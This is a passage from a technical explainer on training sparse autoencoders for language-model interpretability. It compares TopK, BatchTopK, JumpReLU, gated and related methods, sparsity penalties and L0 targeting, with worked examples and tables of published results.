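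After the switch, the threshold gives an L0 of about K on data like the training data, but L0 can change a lot on different data. If every pre-activation in the example were half as large, a threshold of 0.5 would leave only one latent active across the three inputs (the 1.2 in input B, now 0.6), and L0 would fall from 2 to 0.33. If every pre-activation were 1.5 times as large, seven would pass and L0 would rise to 2.33. TopK would select the same latents in all three cases. Rescaling each input to a standard length protects against changes of scale, but L0 can still change if the new texts contain more or fewer features per token.

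Extra latents don't necessarily improve the reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues replaced TopK with a fixed threshold in trained SAEs, the error matched that of TopK as long as L0 stayed below the training K, but was worse above it. They trained these SAEs with TopK, so the size of the effect may differ for BatchTopK. Still, a researcher who applies a BatchTopK SAE to new kinds of text should at least measure L0 again.

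### BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on one billion tokens of web text, using layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They set K to 16, 32 and 64. On GPT-2 small they also varied the dictionary size from 3,072 to 24,576 latents with K fixed at 32, and on Gemma they used 16,384 latents.

BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models and preserved the language model's predictions better. On GPT-2 small, it also did better on both measures than JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, at all three sparsity levels. On Gemma, it reconstructed better than JumpReLU at all three levels but preserved the model's predictions better only at K = 16. The number of latents BatchTopK activated per input ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the inputs with few active latents were the marker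 that opens each text, which carries little information.

To match L0 values of roughly 16, 32 and 64 with JumpReLU, Bussmann and colleagues needed sparsity coefficients from 0.0008 to 0.004 on GPT-2 small and from 0.001 to 0.02 on Gemma, a fivefold range on the first model and a twentyfold range on the second. With BatchTopK, they set k directly to 16, 32 and 64.

They report the errors only in plots. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, later published numerical results for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with K = 32 for TopK and BatchTopK. The table gives the squared error on web text, relative to a baseline.

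| Latents | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.051 |
| 6,144 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| 12,288 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| 24,576 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.051 |

BatchTopK is never better than TopK here, which contradicts Bussmann and colleagues. I wouldn't put much weight on this result, because some of the runs probably failed. TopK's error quadruples between the first two rows, and doubling the dictionary should not cause that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used a batch size of 128 instead of 4,096, and a standard JumpReLU coefficient without matching L0.

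### The choice of K

Fixing K removes the search for a coefficient, but K must still be chosen, and reconstruction error is a poor guide. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports a test of TopK SAEs at three dictionary sizes and three values of K, with three seeds for each combination. Raising K from 32 to 128 reduced the error in the largest dictionary (12,288 latents) from 1.35 to 0.89. The same increase reduced sensitivity to rare features, measured with paraphrased text, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Dictionary size changed sensitivity by only about 1.9 points.

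A likely reason is that pre-activations crowd together near the cutoff. When those ranked just above and below K are almost equal, a small change in wording can swap one latent for another. The share of cases near the cutoff rose from 10% at K = 32 to 27% at K = 64 and 54% at K = 128.

Increasing K can also reduce interpretability. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that individual latents became harder to characterise as K grew from 10 to 160 in BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents.

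A trained SAE also depends on the K it was trained with. Gao and colleagues changed K after training and found that the error kept improving slightly beyond the original value, then became substantially worse. Adding the loss at 4K, weighted by one eighth, to the usual training loss prevented this. The resulting SAE worked over the whole range of K but did slightly worse at the original K.

### One threshold for every latent

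BatchTopK's single threshold also has to suit latents with very different activation sizes. Suppose one latent's feature usually has size 3 and its interference reaches 0.9, while another latent's feature usually has size 0.6 and its interference reaches 0.2. With a shared threshold of 0.7, the first latent fires on interference and the second usually misses its feature.

The encoder biases could correct this. Lowering the first latent's bias by 0.3 moves its cutoff to 1.0, and raising the second's by 0.2 moves it to 0.5. But the first latent would then output 2.7 instead of 3, and the second 0.8 instead of 0.6. Even if training reached these biases, it would probably not be because they correct the cutoffs, since the gradient reflects only how a bias changes the outputs of selected latents, not which latents it causes to be selected.

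### Different seeds, different latents

Two TopK SAEs can learn quite different dictionaries even with the same K and the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Each SAE in their main pair had 32,768 latents. They trained both on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

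Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% were shared for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

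The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more seeds were added. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72. Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better explanations on average, but a single run evidently misses some interpretable ones.

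On GPT-2, standard and gated SAEs, which are trained with an L1 penalty, shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose report that the difference remains when they control for sparsity. Earlier researchers had found that L1 SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents, but those SAEs were smaller, which also increases overlap.

It isn't clear why TopK does worse. Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence to the loss having many local optima, but that is also true of SAEs with an L1 penalty. The early lock-in that Makhzani and Frey described could contribute, since small initial differences would decide which latents get trained. But Paulo and Belrose found that a larger K reduced the overlap, whereas one might expect less lock-in when each input trains more latents. They also found that longer training increased the overlap.

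### Letting the input set the count

Several newer methods loosen the fixed budget. *SoftSAE* (2026) proposes predicting a separate K for each input and keeping that many latents. Without a constraint on K, the SAE could lower its error by activating the whole dictionary, so a penalty applies when the expected value of K exceeds a chosen budget. The user still has to choose the budget and the penalty's weight.

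Wang, Zhang and colleagues try to do without either. Their Sparsemax SAE computes a similarity score $s_i$ between the input and each dictionary entry, and then outputs

$$f_i = \max(0,\, s_i - \tau), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i f_i = 1.$$

With the numbers in the earlier table as scores, $\tau$ is 0.475 for input A, 0.25 for B and 0.08 for C, which leaves four, two and five latents active. Input C activates the most latents because its scores are low and close together, not because it contains the most. If all of C's scores doubled, only two latents would be active. Sparsity therefore depends on the scale of the scores. Training determines that scale through the reconstruction error alone, and L0 cannot be set directly.

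In the text experiments of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the Sparsemax SAE had the lowest error at every dictionary size. With 3,072 latents, for example, its error was 0.005, against 0.014 for TopK and BatchTopK. But the tables don't give its L0 on text, so the lower error could come from activating more latents.

They also suggest using the method to choose K for other SAEs. On images, their SAE activated 24 latents on average, so they retrained TopK and BatchTopK with K = 24 instead of 32 and measured image classification from the reconstructions. BatchTopK improved slightly or moderately in all five settings, while TopK improved in three and got worse in two. The comparison covers only two values of K, so we can't tell whether 24 is a good choice or whether a lower K would have done better.

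### Adding a penalty back to TopK

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, keep K fixed and reintroduce a sparsity penalty, this time on the positive pre-activations before selection. They test two versions separately. One is an L1 penalty on the latents that TopK does not select, which pushes near misses towards zero and leaves the selected outputs alone. The other penalises the ratio

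$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert_1}{\lVert a \rVert_2},$$

where $a$ is the vector of pre-activations after a ReLU. For four equal values the ratio is 2, and for a single value it is 1, so its square acts as a count of the effectively active latents. Halving every value leaves the ratio unchanged, so this penalty has no direct incentive to shrink outputs.

The experiments used SAEs with 8,192 latents, trained on image embeddings from three vision models, with two datasets and K = 32, 64 and 128. The first penalty raised the average monosemanticity score in all 18 combinations, by 0.008 to 0.128, and explained variance never fell by more than 0.001. The score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. It uses the same embeddings that the SAE was trained on, but a check with human labels also showed an improvement. For one model at K = 64, the most common class among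 a latent's activating images made up 20.7% of them on average, up from 15.0%. It is an open question whether any of these results carry over to language models.

The ratio penalty gave smaller gains in interpretability but made the SAEs less dependent on K. When Jacquier and colleagues kept fewer latents active after training than during it, the SAEs with this penalty had lower error than plain TopK. When they kept more, the error rose for plain TopK but stayed almost flat with either penalty.

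Both penalties have to skip latents that TopK selects for no input in the batch. Those latents get no reconstruction gradient, so a penalty would only push them further down. When Jacquier and colleagues applied the first penalty to all latents, the number of dead latents in one configuration rose from 40 to 2,514. The penalties also bring back a coefficient, which Jacquier and colleagues tuned separately for each combination, although a poor choice no longer changes L0.

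## Learning a threshold for each latent

BatchTopK applies one threshold to the whole dictionary. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold and learn it along with the weights. Learning the threshold is difficult because it only determines whether a latent fires, so its gradient, like that of L0, is zero almost everywhere. Two slightly earlier designs, gated SAEs and ProLU, addressed this problem.

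### Gated SAEs and ProLU

A gated SAE computes two pre-activations for each latent. One decides whether the latent fires and the other decides how strongly:

$$z_i^{\text{gate}} = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{gate}}, \qquad z_i^{\text{mag}} = e^{r_i}\, w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{mag}}.$$

The output is $\text{ReLU}(z_i^{\text{mag}})$ if $z_i^{\text{gate}}$ is positive, and zero otherwise. Both use the same encoder direction, so the design adds only two numbers per latent, a scale $r_i$ and a second bias. Rearranging the condition for firing shows that the latent fires when $z_i^{\text{mag}}$ exceeds

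$$\theta_i = b_i^{\text{mag}} - e^{r_i}\, b_i^{\text{gate}}.$$

When this value is positive, a gated latent is a JumpReLU latent whose threshold comes from its two biases. For example, if $r_i = 0$, the magnitude bias is 0 and the gate bias is −0.4, the threshold is 0.4. As in the earlier example, a projection of 0.9 then gives an output of 0.9.

The step from "off" to "on" passes no gradient to the gate bias, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the gate on a substitute task. Their loss is

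$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{ReLU}(z_i^{\text{gate}}) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{gate}} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_{\text{gate}}$ is a second reconstruction, made from the positive gate pre-activations with a frozen copy of the decoder. The last two terms are the loss of an ordinary L1 SAE, so in the earlier example with a single latent, they give the gate a bias of $-\lambda/2$. The magnitude path can then output the full size of the input, because the penalty applies only to the gate.

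Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and standard SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The second reconstruction can increase training compute by as much as 50%, so they gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents. At many sites, the gated SAEs still preserved the model's predictions equally well with about half the L0. Their reconstructions on the one-layer model showed no shrinkage. Human raters judged the interpretability of 342 latents without knowing which SAE each came from. Gated latents scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

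Giving the two paths separate encoder directions made the reconstruction slightly worse. Detecting a feature and estimating its size therefore seem to need different biases, but not different directions.

Glen Taggart developed ProLU at about the same time. ProLU outputs a latent's projection before the bias is added, $m_i$, when both $m_i$ and $m_i + b_i$ are positive, and zero otherwise. A negative bias therefore sets a threshold of $-b_i$ without being subtracted from the output, while a positive bias has no effect. Konda and colleagues had earlier used the same unit with a fixed threshold.

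The true gradient of ProLU's output with respect to $b_i$ is zero, so Taggart used a substitute, called a straight-through estimator. In the simpler of his two versions, $b_i$ receives the same gradient as a ReLU's bias would, which depends on every input that activates the latent. With a threshold of 0.4, a projection of 5 counts as much as one of 0.41, although a small increase in the threshold could silence only the second. ProLU improved on standard L1 SAEs but reconstructed less well than gated and TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

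### JumpReLU and the gradient of the average loss

A JumpReLU SAE keeps the threshold as a separate parameter and penalises the number of active latents directly. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues write both with the step function $H(u)$, which is 1 when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$f_i = z_i\, H(z_i - \theta_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} H(z_i - \theta_i).$$

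The sum counts the active latents, so its average over inputs is L0. For one latent and an input of size $x$ along its direction, firing removes an error of $x^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$. The best rule is therefore a JumpReLU, which outputs $x$ unchanged when $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$ and zero otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the threshold is about 0.45. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows more generally that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each solve a problem of this kind with a different sparsity penalty.

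The threshold appears only inside step functions, so the gradient of the loss with respect to it is zero on any single input. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the latent's pre-activations on four inputs are 0.1, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.41 changes no output, and the loss stays the same until the threshold reaches 0.45, where it jumps.

Averaged over a very large amount of text, however, the loss changes smoothly. Some inputs always have pre-activations between 0.40 and 0.41, and raising the threshold silences the latent on those. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of this average loss:

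$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \rho_i(\theta_i) \left( \mathbb{E}\left[\, I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i \,\right] - \lambda \right), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

Here $\rho_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how many inputs a small change in the threshold would affect. $I_i$ is the extra error from silencing the latent on one of those inputs, and $\lambda$ is the resulting reduction in the penalty. This definition of $I_i$ assumes that $\hat{x}$ counts the latent at half strength exactly at the threshold. The threshold stops moving when the latent reduces the squared error by $\lambda$ on average across inputs that barely activate it.

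### Estimating the gradient from a batch

Almost no input has a pre-activation exactly at the threshold. Statisticians handle this problem with kernel density estimation, which in its simplest form counts the samples in a narrow window and divides by the window's width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues build such an estimate into training with two made-up derivatives:

$$\frac{\eth f_i}{\eth \theta_i} = -\frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\, K\!\left(\frac{z_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\eth H(z_i - \theta_i)}{\eth \theta_i} = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, K\!\left(\frac{z_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

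The symbol $\eth$ marks a made-up derivative. $K$ is a kernel function, unrelated to the K of TopK, and $\varepsilon$ is the bandwidth. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mostly use a rectangular kernel, which is 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere, so only pre-activations within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold contribute to the threshold's gradient. Triangular, Gaussian and other common kernels gave similar results.

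The SAE computes its outputs with the real step function and uses the substitutes only to compute gradients. For a batch of $N$ inputs, the gradient on the threshold is then

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( I_i(x_n) - \lambda \right) K\!\left(\frac{z_i(x_n) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

which is a kernel density estimate of the gradient of the average loss. ProLU's substitute gradient has no comparable derivation from the loss.

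The table applies the formula to the four pre-activations above, with $\theta_i = 0.4$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, so the window runs from 0.3 to 0.5. We assume each input lies along the latent's direction, so the reconstruction is perfect whenever the latent fires.

| Pre-activation | Fires? | In the window? | $I_i$ | $(I_i - \lambda)/\varepsilon$, if in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
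| 0.10 | no | no | – | 0 |
| 0.35 | no | yes | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 0.45 | yes | yes | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.90 | yes | no | – | 0 |

Only the two middle inputs affect the threshold. Their contributions average 0.1 over the batch, and since gradient descent moves against the gradient, the threshold falls towards its ideal value of $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the contributions become 0.4 and −1, the average over the batch is −0.15, and the threshold rises towards its new ideal value of 0.45.

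In this recipe, the L0 penalty affects only the thresholds. The weights and biases receive gradients only from the reconstruction error, so, as in TopK, there is no L1 shrinkage. The encoder bias still helps determine when a latent fires, but training adjusts it only to correct the sizes of the outputs.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope settings

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens from one of three kinds of activation at layer 9, 20 or 31. At a given L0, JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions better than gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK, often slightly better. JumpReLU also needs no auxiliary loss or sorting of pre-activations, so each training step takes less compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the method a mild improvement, and Bussmann and colleagues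 later got better reconstructions from BatchTopK.

Five raters judged 405 latents and found the three kinds of SAE about equally interpretable. In an automatic test, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. JumpReLU SAEs did slightly better than gated ones, but scores varied much more between latents than between methods.

JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents, but they and TopK SAEs had more dense latents than gated SAEs. Fewer than 0.06% of the latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, even in the SAEs with the highest L0. In this dictionary, 0.06% is 78 latents, and 78 latents firing that often would add at least 7.8 to an L0 that was below 100.

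Google DeepMind then used the method to train *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a public release of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. The release has over 2,000 SAEs if versions with different sparsity levels are counted separately. Training took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

All the training runs shared these settings:

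- **Inputs:** a fixed factor scales the activations to a mean squared length of 1.
- **Thresholds:** every $\theta_i$ starts at 0.001, and the bandwidth is 0.001.
- **Biases:** every encoder bias starts at zero.
- **Penalty:** $\lambda$ rises linearly from zero over the first 10,000 steps, then stays constant.
- **Optimisation:** the learning rate is 0.00007 and the batch size is 4,096.

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ to get different levels of sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues consider the need to search for a suitable $\lambda$ JumpReLU's major drawback, although *Jumping Ahead* also describes a way to target a particular L0 directly, using a squared penalty on the distance from it.

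### Sensitivity to bandwidth, scale and noise

A narrow bandwidth makes the gradient noisy because few pre-activations fall in the window. If 0.1% of a latent's pre-activations fall in the window, a batch of 4,096 contains about four of them. If 0.01% do, about two in three batches contain none. Lieberum and colleagues found that when the bandwidth is too narrow, the thresholds fail to train and the SAE doesn't become sparse.

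A wide bandwidth reduces the noise but biases the estimate, because it includes inputs that a small change in the threshold wouldn't affect. In the example above, silencing the latent on an input exactly at the threshold of 0.4 adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the squared error. But if pre-activations are evenly spread over the window, the estimated increase is only 0.14. With $\lambda = 0.15$, the threshold should fall to 0.39, but the estimate makes it rise to 0.41. Lieberum and colleagues found that a bandwidth that is too wide gives good sparsity but worse reconstruction, which is consistent with the threshold settling too high.

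In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers suspected that a single constant bandwidth is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others. A separate bandwidth for each latent might help, but this would require a reliable way to adjust the bandwidths during training. The developers had also tried to reduce gradient noise with larger batches and momentum, but saw little benefit for the same number of tokens.

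The bandwidth also has to match the scale of the activations. If all activations become ten times as large, the thresholds and the bandwidth must also grow tenfold to have the same effect. The coefficient $\lambda$ must grow a hundredfold, whereas an L1 coefficient would need to grow only tenfold. According to Lieberum and colleagues, the lengths of raw activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so settings chosen for one layer or site work poorly at another without rescaling.

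Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* when they trained several kinds of SAE on language and image models. Training was highly sensitive to the hyperparameters until they divided the activations by their overall standard deviation. Training was then stable across layers, and they could use the same settings for several models, including a starting threshold of 0.5 for JumpReLU.

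Noise in the pre-activations can also change L0. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports adding noise before the threshold while training JumpReLU SAEs towards an L0 of 256. At the two highest noise levels, L0 ended at 122 and 203, because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 was 30% above the target. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs kept their L0 by construction.

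### Slow training

Even with normalised inputs, the original recipe can appear not to work for a long time. One researcher reports that L0 barely fell during most of training, and that raising $\lambda$ seemed to have no effect until after about a billion tokens. Successful runs needed roughly two billion tokens, and the researcher never got the recipe to work on small synthetic problems. This is one person's experience without published training curves, but the original settings make the account plausible.

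The original implementation trains the logarithm of each threshold to keep the threshold positive. Its optimiser, Adam, changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step when the gradients consistently point the same way. At a learning rate of 0.00007, raising a threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 therefore takes about 56,000 steps, or 230 million tokens. If 50 equal, perpendicular features add up to a vector of length 1, each has size 0.14, so a final threshold of 0.05 is plausible.

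Adam changes a threshold more slowly when its gradients are rare. If the window contained a sample in only one batch out of ten, the same rise would take about three times as long, or roughly 700 million tokens. These are rough estimates, and other implementations may use different learning rates.

### Anthropic's recipe

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a different way of training JumpReLU SAEs in January 2025. The loss in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) is

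$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i=1}^{M} \tanh\left( c\, f_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2 \right) + \lambda_P \sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 ,$$

with $c = 4$, $\lambda_P = 0.000003$ and a bandwidth of 2. Anthropic gives values of around 10 for $\lambda_S$ in one place and a default of 20 in another. The dictionary directions can have any length, so the loss multiplies each output by the length of its direction.

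The tanh term replaces the L0 penalty. For directions of length 1, the penalty is $0.38\lambda_S$ for an output of 0.1, $0.96\lambda_S$ for an output of 0.5 and $0.999\lambda_S$ for an output of 1. The term therefore approximately counts active latents, except those with weak activations. Unlike an exact count, it slopes at small outputs and so provides a gradient there.

Anthropic had tried a tanh penalty a year earlier, before it used JumpReLU. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the penalty gave a better sparsity-reconstruction frontier than L1, often by a wide margin, but the latents were much harder to interpret. Many more latents fired often than with L1, with the most frequent firing on over 10% of inputs, and changing the penalty's two parameters didn't fix this. Anthropic dropped the idea. The 2025 note uses the penalty again but doesn't report whether the problem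 recurred.

Anthropic also lets the sparsity penalty affect all the SAE's parameters, not just the thresholds. In its formulas, the made-up derivative still applies only to the threshold. But the tanh term depends on the outputs $f_i$, so on inputs where a latent fires, its ordinary gradient reaches the encoder weights, the encoder bias and the length of the dictionary direction. The penalty can therefore lower a latent's bias as well as raise its threshold. It can also shrink weak activations somewhat, because the tanh still has a noticeable slope there.

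The last term, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, applies to inactive latents, and Anthropic found it extremely helpful against dead latents. Its coefficient has to be very small because most latents are inactive on most inputs. As printed, the term uses the output $f_i$, which is zero for an inactive latent, so it can lower the threshold but can't raise the bias. *Sparse but Wrong*, which uses Anthropic's recipe for its JumpReLU SAEs, uses the pre-activation $z_i$ instead, so the term also raises the bias of an inactive latent.

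Anthropic initializes the biases so that each latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/M$ of inputs. Its SAEs therefore start far from sparse, with an L0 of about 10,000. Anthropic considers this initialization important for avoiding dead latents. The coefficient $\lambda_S$ then rises linearly from zero over all of training.

### Comparing the two bandwidths

Anthropic's bandwidth of 2 is 2,000 times the original recipe's 0.001, partly because the two recipes scale activations differently. The original scales them to a mean squared length of 1, and Anthropic scales them to a mean length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is their number of dimensions. With 2,304 dimensions, Anthropic's inputs are about 48 times as long, so its bandwidth corresponds to about 0.04 on the original scale, which is still about 40 times as wide as the original's. This conversion assumes dictionary directions of length 1, which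 Anthropic doesn't enforce.

The recipes also differ in how many pre-activations lie in the window when training starts. Anthropic's thresholds begin at about 1.1, so the window runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. Its encoder weights begin very small, and the biases place the pre-activations close to the threshold. If activations pointed in random directions, nearly all pre-activations of an SAE with 32,768 latents would start inside the window. In the original recipe, about 2% would, and that share would fall as the thresholds rose. Anthropic's thresholds therefore receive a gradient from many more inputs, though that gradient is more biased.

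Anthropic published no benchmark and said it had not extensively tested the individual choices. The researcher who struggled with the original recipe later found Anthropic's much easier to use. L0 responded to the sparsity coefficient as it does in an L1 SAE, without needing a very long training run. Training also worked on small synthetic problems, where L0 tended to settle near the true value. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained with Anthropic's recipe did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0 in a test of predicting properties of text from 16 latents.

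These results don't show which of Anthropic's changes matters most. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with synthetic data, followed the original procedure but raised the starting threshold and the bandwidth to 1.0, shortened the initial directions to length 0.5 and adjusted the penalty automatically. Its JumpReLU SAEs performed well, with few dead latents. The original procedure's failures on synthetic problems may therefore have come largely from a threshold and a bandwidth that were too small for the data, rather than from its L0 penalty.

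### Use in 2025 and 2026

Modern SAEs often use JumpReLU or BatchTopK, according to *Train SAEs*, a guide from OpenMOSS, a group that develops SAE software. *Training SAEs*, Decode Research's documentation for the SAELens library, lists four sparsity settings for JumpReLU: the penalty coefficient, its warm-up, the starting threshold and the bandwidth. For TopK and BatchTopK, it lists only the number of active latents.

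Several releases keep the original estimator. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses it for SAEs trained on medical text. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with the original bandwidth of 0.001. They raised the learning rate to 0.0002 and the batch size to 20,480, and set target L0 values of 80 and 160 instead of searching for a coefficient.

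*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's second release, also uses JumpReLU and covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It keeps the first release's input scaling, bandwidth, starting threshold and learning rate. It uses a squared penalty instead, with L0 targets between 10 and 150 for the SAEs, and lengthens the penalty's warm-up from 10,000 to 50,000 steps.

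They also added a penalty on latents that fire too often. A latent's activation frequency is the average of its step function over a batch, so the same made-up derivative gives the frequency a gradient. An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues found that latents with higher frequencies were slightly less interpretable, which is a reason to remove them.

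But the penalty may also worsen reconstructions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had suspected that removing dense latents from JumpReLU SAEs could reduce their reconstruction quality to roughly that of gated SAEs. If dense latents reflect real structure in the activations, as Sun and colleagues found, an SAE without them has to spread that structure over several rarer latents or leave it out of the reconstruction.

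## Adjusting the penalty during training to reach a target L0

With a fixed sparsity coefficient $\lambda$, researchers learn an SAE's L0 only after training it. Two methods let them choose L0 in advance. One penalizes the squared distance between L0 and a target instead of using the ordinary sparsity penalty, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope 2. The other keeps the ordinary penalty and raises or lowers $\lambda$ during training in response to the current L0.

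### Penalising the distance from the target

For a target $L^*$, the squared penalty is

$$\lambda \left( \frac{L_0}{L^*} - 1 \right)^2 ,$$

where $L_0$ is the average over a batch, so a single input can still activate far more or fewer latents than the target. In a JumpReLU SAE, the penalty's gradient on a latent's threshold is

$$-\lambda_{\text{eff}}\, \rho_i(\theta_i), \qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2\lambda}{L^*} \left( \frac{L_0}{L^*} - 1 \right),$$

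where $\rho_i(\theta_i)$ is again the density of the latent's pre-activations at its threshold. An ordinary L0 penalty has the same gradient with a constant $\lambda$ in place of $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$, so it can only push thresholds up. The effective coefficient $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ is positive above the target, zero at the target and negative below it. When too few latents fire, the squared penalty therefore pushes thresholds down.

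The table applies this to the earlier JumpReLU example, which had a threshold of 0.4 and two pre-activations in the window. The target of 100 and the weight $\lambda = 50$ are invented. The gradient includes the reconstruction error, and a positive gradient lowers the threshold.

| L0 | $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ | Gradient on the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.30 | −0.40 | rises |
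| 114 | 0.14 | 0 | stays |
| 100 | 0 | 0.35 | falls |
| 90 | −0.10 | 0.60 | falls faster |

The threshold stays put at an L0 of 114, not 100. At the target the penalty has no gradient, but the reconstruction error still favours a lower threshold. L0 has to exceed the target before the penalty can balance it. If an ordinary L0 penalty would need a coefficient $\lambda_{\text{need}}$ to hold L0 at that level, the relative excess is

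$$\frac{L_0}{L^*} - 1 = \frac{\lambda_{\text{need}}\, L^*}{2\lambda}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the excess. With $\lambda = 500$, the threshold in the example would stay constant at an L0 of 101.4. But a larger $\lambda$ also makes the thresholds react more strongly to chance variation in L0 between batches.

### When noise moves L0 off target

The noise experiment from *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, mentioned earlier, tests the squared penalty under difficult conditions. A variational SAE adds random noise to each latent's pre-activation and learns how much noise to add. The noise was meant to limit how much information each latent carries and so favour more general features. The experiment used SAEs with 2,048 latents on the 512-dimensional activations of a one-layer language model, and the JumpReLU versions had a target L0 of 256. The table gives averages over several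 seeds for some of the starting noise levels.

| Starting noise (standard deviation) | L0 reached | Distance from target | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 269.5 | +5% | 0.921 |
| 0.050 | 270.3 | +6% | 0.785 |
| 0.135 | 268.1 | +5% | 0.707 |
| 0.174 | 319.4 | +25% | 0.679 |
| 0.223 | 331.4 | +29% | 0.635 |
| 0.368 | 202.7 | −21% | 0.467 |
| 0.607 | 121.7 | −52% | 0.340 |

Different seeds gave nearly the same L0, with a standard deviation of at most 5.9, so chance doesn't explain why L0 missed the target. Even without noise, L0 ended 5% above the target. The balance between the penalty and the reconstruction error would produce such an excess, but the thresholds may not have settled, since the runs lasted only 10,000 steps.

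According to the paper, L0 was low at the two highest noise levels because the thresholds fell too slowly to keep up with the noise. The balance condition suggests another possible cause. When noise alone makes a latent fire, the latent's output adds error, so silencing it improves the reconstruction. If this happens often enough, the reconstruction error pushes the threshold up, and L0 settles below the target no matter how long training lasts. Neither explanation accounts for the excess of 25% to 29% at intermediate noise levels.

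Missing the target L0 can also distort conclusions about other properties. Across all ten noise levels tested, explained variance had a correlation of 0.96 with selection stability, the degree to which two noisy passes over the same token activated the same latents. Among the seven levels with an L0 between 240 and 320, the correlation was −0.55, so the strong positive correlation came entirely from the three levels where L0 was far off target. These results come from one layer of one small model, and most SAEs are trained without such noise.

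### A target without threshold parameters

The squared penalty also works for SAEs that have no threshold parameters. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replace the fixed activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials:

$$f_i = C_{\text{out}} \max\left( 0,\; \frac{P(z_i / C_{\text{in}})}{Q(z_i / C_{\text{in}})} \right).$$

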